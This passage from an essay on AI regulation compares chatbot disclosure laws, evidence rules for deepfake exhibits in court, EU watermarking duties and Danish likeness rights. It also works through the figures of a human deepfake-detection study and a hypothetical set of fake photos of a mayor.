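Being fooled is a large part of the harm when a chatbot poses as a salesperson or a customer's friend, so California's test of whether a reasonable person would be misled suits that case.

Emotional attachment is different because people who sign up for an AI companion usually know it is an AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that someone can confide in a machine without mistaking it for a person. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion, many of them often or for emotional conversations. That figure is not evidence that they thought a person was replying. Interface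 argues that people are also not safe from a chatbot's persuasion just because it is obviously AI.

New York requires an AI companion to disclose that it is not human at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that, whatever the user believes. Washington's Chatbot Disclosure Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. These rules are easy to apply because nobody has to run a survey or decide what a reasonable person would believe. They also stay the same when a chatbot's voice becomes less robotic.

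Unconditional disclosure may still do little about attachment, because most users already know they are talking to an AI. Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every night sees the opening notice but never reaches the three-hour reminder, and after a hundred nights she has probably stopped reading the notice.

Other parts of these laws address attachment more directly. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The chatbot's operator must have procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, whatever the user believes about the chatbot. Every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

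This kind of trigger has drawbacks too. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may have to monitor and store intimate conversations to detect a crisis. It may also be unclear when repeated visits to a chatbot amount to a sustained relationship. That uncertainty can be expensive for operators where users can sue. In Oregon, users will be able to sue for $1,000 per violation from 2027.

### AI-made exhibits in court

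A court needs to know whether an exhibit is authentic, and seeming authentic is only weak evidence of that. The US Federal Rules of Evidence require only enough evidence for a jury to find that a photograph or recording is what the party offering it claims. For a recording, someone familiar with the speaker can meet this requirement by identifying the voice. That was reasonable when few people could imitate a voice well, but in Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners judged a voice clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time.

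*Can You Trust What You See?*, published in June 2026, tested whether people could tell genuine photographs from AI-generated ones. The researchers collected 200 genuine pictures of things such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had an AI model describe each one, then gave the descriptions to six generators, which produced 1,200 matching fakes. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged ten genuine and ten AI pictures. Overall, they were right 64.8 per cent of the time.

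The table compares the generators. Its d′ values use the participants' overall false-alarm rate of 35.8 per cent, which is the share of genuine photographs they called AI.

| Generator | AI pictures caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | ≈1.8 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | ≈1.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | ≈0.7 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | ≈0.4 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | ≈0.4 |
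| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | ≈0.3 |

The researchers conclude that people did no better than chance on the last two generators, because they identified about half of the fakes. But participants mislabelled only about 36 per cent of the genuine photographs as AI, so they could still perceive a small difference. With equal numbers of genuine photographs and fakes from either generator, they would have been right about 57 per cent of the time, which is far too low for a court to rely on.

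Rejecting genuine evidence may be a larger problem than missing fakes. Participants judged 51 per cent of real receipts to be AI-generated, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. If 50 of 1,000 photographs in a set of disputes were fake, people with these error rates would catch about 33 of the fakes and wrongly reject about 340 genuine photographs, so a court that excluded every picture that looked artificial would mostly exclude genuine evidence.

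Participants also worked under conditions unlike those of a trial. They could not enlarge the pictures, and they had no witnesses, case file or record of who had handled the evidence. Nearly all the written explanations were in Chinese, so the sample does not represent American jurors. The four AI models tested for screening erred in the opposite direction, accepting every genuine photograph but catching only 6 per cent of the hardest generator's fakes. The researchers recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and records of where a file came from.

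American rule-makers have moved slowly. In August 2025, a federal committee published a proposed Rule 707 and invited comments until February 2026. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. It mainly concerns output that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a software analysis, rather than fakes presented as real photographs. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

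The committee held back a separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under that draft, a party who alleges that an exhibit is an AI fabrication must first offer enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side must then show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The trigger is evidence of fabrication, so a party cannot force an inquiry just by saying that any video might be fake. This limits the liar's dividend, but it puts the first burden on the victim of a forgery. If the fake is perfect, she cannot point to a visible flaw and needs other proof, such as the file's history or evidence that she was somewhere else.

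### Marking everything made with AI

A provenance-based rule applies because AI made the material, however it looks. The main example is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Nobody has to decide whether a viewer would be deceived, and the duty stays the same when the public becomes more suspicious.

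Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the rules for marking AI-generated content in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. Images, audio and video that people share online need both digitally signed metadata, which is stored with the file, and a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself that people cannot perceive. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text of under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs no mark. Providers must generally offer a free tool that detects their marks, but they may limit the tool for plain text to verified experts because it is less reliable.

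People can avoid or remove the marks that a marking rule requires. Some generators do not add them, and anyone can run an open-weight generator on their own computer without a watermark. *Can You Trust What You See?* also describes a simple way to remove a watermark by passing the picture through a second model, which repaints it slightly but leaves it looking the same to a viewer. A marking rule is therefore most reliable for people who are not trying to deceive anyone.

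Incomplete marking can also make unmarked fakes more convincing. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers considered the false headlines without warnings more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures online are AI-generated, that viewers have a d′ of 1 and no bias, and that nothing carries a label. Viewers take about 93 of the AI pictures for real. Platforms then use the marks to put visible labels on 240 of the AI pictures, but the makers of the other 60 remove the marks. If viewers now trust every unlabelled picture, they are wrong about 60 AI pictures instead of 93. But the labels have helped the people most determined to deceive, because viewers used to believe about 19 of those 60 pictures and now believe all of them.

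Visible labels are also less effective if they appear on everything. Interface points out that a harmless picture gets the same label as a potentially misleading deepfake, and viewers cannot tell from the label whether the content is accurate. The EU reduces this problem by using both kinds of trigger. Providers put invisible marks on nearly all AI output, while businesses and public bodies must visibly label deepfakes and some published text. Viewers see fewer labels than if every marked picture had one, and anyone who doubts an unlabelled picture can still check it for a mark.

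### Likeness, intent and damage

Another approach is to protect the person shown. In 2025, the Danish government proposed changing its copyright law to let people object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice without consent. The draft was due to take effect on 31 March 2026 and included an exception for satire and parody. Such a right fits the harm of a sexual deepfake better than a test of deception does, because an imitation could be unlawful even if it carried a label.

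The word "realistic" still leaves a perception test in the Danish draft, although a lower one than "indistinguishable". To enforce a likeness right, the victim also has to find the imitation and either identify the publisher or get a platform to act. The right doesn't help when a fake shows an invented person, a burning factory or a damaged bridge.

Triggers based on intent or damage don't restrict harmless uses, whatever technology people use. They also fit free-speech law more easily, because fraud and defamation are long-established exceptions that generally require real harm. But under an intent test, a prosecutor has to prove what the publisher, who is often anonymous, was thinking, and a damage test usually applies only after someone has been harmed. Legislators who try to act earlier by punishing a risk of harm face the objection that defeated Hawaii's law.

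### Four versions of one picture

Suppose there are four pictures of a mayor. Three are fakes that show the mayor taking an envelope of cash, which never happened. The first looks exactly like a real photograph, the second is crude enough for most people to spot, and the third looks as real as the first but has a visible "AI-generated" label. The fourth is a genuine photograph of the mayor shaking hands, which a newspaper has edited lightly with AI.

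| Picture | Perception-based rule | Provenance-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fake | Covered, unless the test is belief and viewers distrust everything | Covered, but hard to enforce if someone has removed the marks |
| Crude fake | Usually not covered, although it fools some people | Covered |
| Labelled fake | Probably not covered while the label is visible | Covered |
| Genuine photograph, lightly edited | Covered if read literally, because people take it for real | Exempt if the edit is standard, covered if it changes the meaning |

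With the perfect fake, both rules require proof that AI made the picture, and a perception-based rule also requires proof that it looks real.

A perception-based rule that uses the average viewer as its standard would not cover the crude fake, so it would not protect the few people who believe the mayor took a bribe. A provenance-based rule would protect them, but it would also apply to harmless AI-generated content such as birthday cards.

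Cropping a fake image can remove its label and leave a picture that people can't tell from a real photograph. A hidden watermark may survive the crop and show where the picture came from, which is a good reason to require a watermark as well as a label. But a fake picture of a mayor naked would still harm her even if it met both requirements.

The edited photograph is a problem for both rules. A literal perception test would cover a photograph that the newspaper had only brightened, because readers cannot see the edit. The European Commission avoids this by giving little weight to insignificant changes when it defines a deepfake. Article 50(2) likewise exempts standard editing, such as minor cropping, colour correction and red-eye removal, but not removing a person from the scene.

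The line between exempt and non-exempt edits is not always clear. Orrick's guide lists blurring and conversion to black and white under both. If a newspaper used AI to blur a child's face in the background of a photo of the mayor shaking hands, it could not tell from the guide whether the photo needed a mark. Readers would see the blur at once, and the photo would still show the handshake accurately.
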